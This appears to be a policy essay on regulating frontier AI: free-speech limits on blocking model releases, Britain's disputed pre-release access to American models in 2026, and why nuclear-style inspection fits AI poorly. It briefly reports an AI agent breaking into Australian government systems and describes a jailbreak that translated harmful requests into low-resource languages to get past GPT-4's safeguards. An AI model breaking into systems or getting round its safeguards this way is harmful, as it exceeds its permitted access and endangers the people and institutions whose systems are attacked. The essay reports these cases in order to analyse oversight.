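Any American law that blocks the release of models will probably face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would damage national security. A lab could argue that a model is made of code and produces text, and that requiring a regulator's approval before release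 is censorship.

Cases about software give the argument some support. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals panel decided that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The decision has little force as precedent, since the full court withdrew it to hear the case again and the government then loosened its rules. But the panel's objections would apply closely to a review with secret criteria and no right of appeal.

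The government's best reply is that it would be regulating what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it online. Because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, the judges applied a less demanding test than they would to a ban on an opinion. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network is further from speech than that program was, and people don't read a file of several hundred billion weights to learn its author's views.

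That reply is less convincing for a model that is dangerous because of its answers. If officials block a model because it explains how to make a nerve agent, they are objecting to the content of text, as the Chinese regulator does when it fails a chatbot for its politics. They could still defend the decision by showing that the instructions would give real help to someone planning a mass killing and that no milder measure would work. A refusal based on "misleading" or "biased" answers would be much harder to defend. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies.

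The objection is strongest for developers who publish weights, because publishing is all they do and other researchers learn from the files. A company that sells access through its own servers looks more like a service operator, so a court may let the government regulate it more freely.

Careful drafting can make a law more likely to survive in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It allowed such a system only if the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove there that the film was unprotected. For AI, those conditions would favour a short order that the government must justify to a judge over an open-ended wait for approval. MONITOR would be the most vulnerable of the three bills to a legal challenge if it had no firm deadline. A duty to admit inspectors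 would be easier to defend than any of the powers to block a release, because reading a lab's test results does not stop the lab from publishing anything.

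## Inspection across borders

Nearly all the labs that build frontier models are in the United States and China, but the models can do harm anywhere with an internet connection. When an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems in June 2026, Australia could demand an explanation, but it had no right to inspect the American lab responsible.

A right of entry is of little use to a government with no lab on its territory. Such a government can regulate what companies sell to its residents, as the EU does, or ask labs for voluntary access, as Britain has mostly done. It can also join other governments in setting up inspections that it could not carry out alone.

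### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI has tested leading models since 2023 by agreement with their developers, with no legal power to demand them. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some companies' models before release, despite an agreement at the AI summit Britain hosted in November 2023.

On 24 September 2026 *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told *Politico* that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American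 companies". By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, saying the model was available only to certain American organisations.

A short head start is reasonable because, if a model can find flaws in American government software, officials will want to repair the software before anyone else can use the model. But giving a few British testers access adds much less risk than a public launch, and if the launch comes before they get access, they have no time to test the model before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. After a launch, the institute can test only the public version unless the company helps.

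On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the report is right, American officials cut off Britain's early access and restored it within weeks, and Britain had no legal way to challenge either decision.

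British ministers were meanwhile undecided whether to legislate. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

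In November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They pointed out that UK AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, control their internal use or halt their deployment. It also acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

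### The dispute over a British testing law

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to have access to advanced models before their commercial release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and also wanted it to cover open-weight models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She put UK AISI's annual funding at £80 million, above the £66 million in earlier accounts, and contrasted it with global AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

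The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that his main worry was that Britain would pass a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that much of the AI race was between the United States and China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

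Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, since the EU already applies its AI Act to American companies that sell models there. But Britain has less bargaining power than the EU. Its economy is about 3 per cent of the world's, while the EU's is roughly a sixth, so a lab would lose less by not selling in Britain.

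Technology companies have kept products out of Europe before. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU. Reynolds therefore has some reason to worry about losing access, though Google's delay lasted only two months.

Officials also fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. That would be a serious loss, since the institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. But the dispute in September showed that this access is insecure even without a British law. A law might not have solved the problem either, because if the US government told a lab to withhold a model from British testers and the British government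 required a test before sale, the lab could obey both by launching in Britain later.

Reynolds's argument is much weaker against smaller duties. Large labs already have to report serious incidents to California and the EU, so sending a similar report to London would take them little extra work and would be a poor reason to leave the British market. Britain also has a major lab to inspect, Google DeepMind, which is based in London. A British right of entry would cover its offices, though its American parent could keep the weights and the most sensitive work elsewhere.

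A country can also protect itself without the labs' cooperation. In September, Narayan argued that testing was not enough and that countries had to strengthen their own defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Better security in hospitals and power stations would help against every dangerous model, including models that inspectors don't know about. But a government still needs to know what the newest models can do to decide which defences to improve first.

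### How the atomic agency inspects

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model for inspecting AI across borders, including in OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority. The agency's main task under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them.

Each of these countries must declare its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. The agency's inspectors visit the sites, compare the operator's records with what they find, and count, weigh and sample the material. They are looking for a gap in a simple sum:

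material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80, it should have 520 kilograms. If inspectors measure 517, they have to find out whether the missing three kilograms are a measurement error or a theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a very large plant, ordinary measurement error can exceed that amount, so inspectors also rely on other evidence.

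Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record whether anyone has moved fuel. The agency times its checks according to how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium, which needs little further work, within about a month, and a loss of plutonium still inside used reactor fuel within about three months.

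These checks work only at sites the agency knows about. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared buildings on a site they had visited regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement now in force in more than 140 countries. Countries that accept it also report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can go to places where the country has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site. They wipe surfaces with cloths and test the cloths for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

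The agency cannot punish a country, but its board can report one to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other countries have a veto. North Korea blocked inspectors after they found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, then left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspections gave other governments warning, but those governments failed to stop the programme.

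### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Inspectors could count specialised chips, the nearest equivalent to plutonium in nuclear inspections. A few companies make the best ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. Inspectors could compare a company's chips with the manufacturer's sales records and put seals on the racks to show whether anyone had removed chips.

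However, counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Inspectors can tell weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel by measuring it, but a lab can use the same chip to answer customers' questions in the morning and train an undeclared model in the afternoon.

Timing inspections is also much harder. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take about three months on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed, so inspectors visiting monthly could catch it in progress. With 300,000 chips it would take about eight days, and a lab could start and finish it between visits. Inspectors would need a continuous record of each chip's work that the lab could not falsify, and nobody yet has a proven way to produce one across a whole data centre.

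The International Atomic Energy Agency's accounting for nuclear material works because nobody can copy plutonium. If eight kilograms leave a plant, its stock falls by eight kilograms. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original intact, so a check of the lab's stock would find nothing missing. Inspectors could examine the security around the weights but could never confirm that no other copy existed. An AI agency would be much better at detecting new training runs than at tracking finished models.

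Nuclear inspectors can often do their work without learning a plant's most valuable secrets. The Additional Protocol lets a country cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as they can still answer the question they came to answer. At an AI lab, the code, training methods and test results are the secrets, but they are also much of the evidence inspectors would need. Countries may also refuse individual nuclear inspectors. The United States and China would probably use the same right to keep each other's inspectors out of their AI labs, so an AI inspection agency would need technical experts from countries that both trusted.

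To get countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would exempt the two countries with nearly all the frontier labs.

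Arms control between rivals is a better precedent for this part of the problem. Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Each side accepted this because it wanted assurance that the other was complying. The United States and China might make a similar bargain over large training runs if both came to fear an uncontrolled race more than they feared inspection. Checking vehicles would not be enough, though, because a model can be sent over a network.

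### Four institutions for frontier AI

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes four institutions that rely on controlling advanced chips. Each country would first regulate its own labs. An International AI Agency would make those national systems consistent and monitor them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system. The fourth institution would be a joint training project for the United States and its allies.

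| Institution | What it needs that does not yet exist |
|---|---|
| National regulation of frontier labs | An American federal law that compels labs to accept oversight |
| International AI Agency | A treaty, a shared safety standard, and a way to verify training without exposing a lab's secrets |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A reliable register of where chips are, and agreement among the countries that make them and their equipment |
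| Joint allied project | Companies willing to pool their best work, secure shared sites, and rules on who controls the models |

Certifying national regulators would need far fewer international inspectors than visiting every lab, and aviation already uses this approach. American officials assess whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. In 2021 they downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the country regained its rating in 2023. The restriction gave Mexico a strong commercial reason to improve its regulator.

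Access to chips could have a similar effect on countries that want to build data centres, but much less on the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The United States controls much of the supply, so it would be hard for others to deny it chips. China already makes its own AI chips, and the threat of being denied foreign ones will weaken as its own improve. China might also see the agreement as a permanent form of the American export controls it already opposes.

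The joint project would put inspectors and developers in the same facilities, making it easier to track what the members were training. But it would exclude China, which could respond by speeding up its own work. Of the four institutions, national regulation is the most useful place to start. It would improve oversight even if the other three never existed, and an international agency would have little to certify without it.

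### Accepting each other's test results

A more modest option is for governments to test models to a common standard and accept each other's results. No foreign official would have to enter a lab, and the lab would not have to repeat the same tests for 20 governments. Testing for one government after another, at two weeks each, would take 40 weeks.

Chemical regulators have accepted test data from other countries since 1981 under an agreement among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If a laboratory tests a chemical by agreed methods and its own government inspects the laboratory, the other members must accept the data. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. The same arrangement would suit AI, because Britain and Japan could accept a model's score on a hacking test but disagree about whether the model was safe enough to sell.

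Governments have been more cautious where security is at stake. About 30 countries recognise each other's certificates for secure computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, but since 2014 it has mostly covered only fairly basic levels of testing. For more demanding tests, many governments want to rely on their own experts or those of close allies. They would probably be just as reluctant to rely on other countries' tests of a model's ability to attack power grids.

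One government's trust in another's inspections can also collapse after a failure. European aviation officials had relied heavily on American approval of Boeing's aircraft, but after the two 737 MAX crashes they carried out their own review before letting the plane fly again. An AI scheme would therefore work better if each government kept the right to repeat another's tests.

Some tests would still have to be done locally. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the same requests in English. A government whose citizens speak such a language could not safely rely on results from English-speaking testers.

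Britain and the United States have run joint tests, and a network of public testing bodies from ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, began work in November 2024. To rely on each other's results, members would still need agreed tests, a way to check the testers, a secure way to share dangerous findings, and a promise from the United States not to cut off its partners. The American threshold for hacking ability is classified, which is a further obstacle because other governments cannot judge a result without knowing what the test measured.

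Britain could propose such a scheme when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification, according to Business Quarter, and has left open the option of introducing British protections before the talks finish. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include the countries that matter most, but either could hold it up. Countries that already test models could begin by accepting each other's results without waiting for all 20 to agree.
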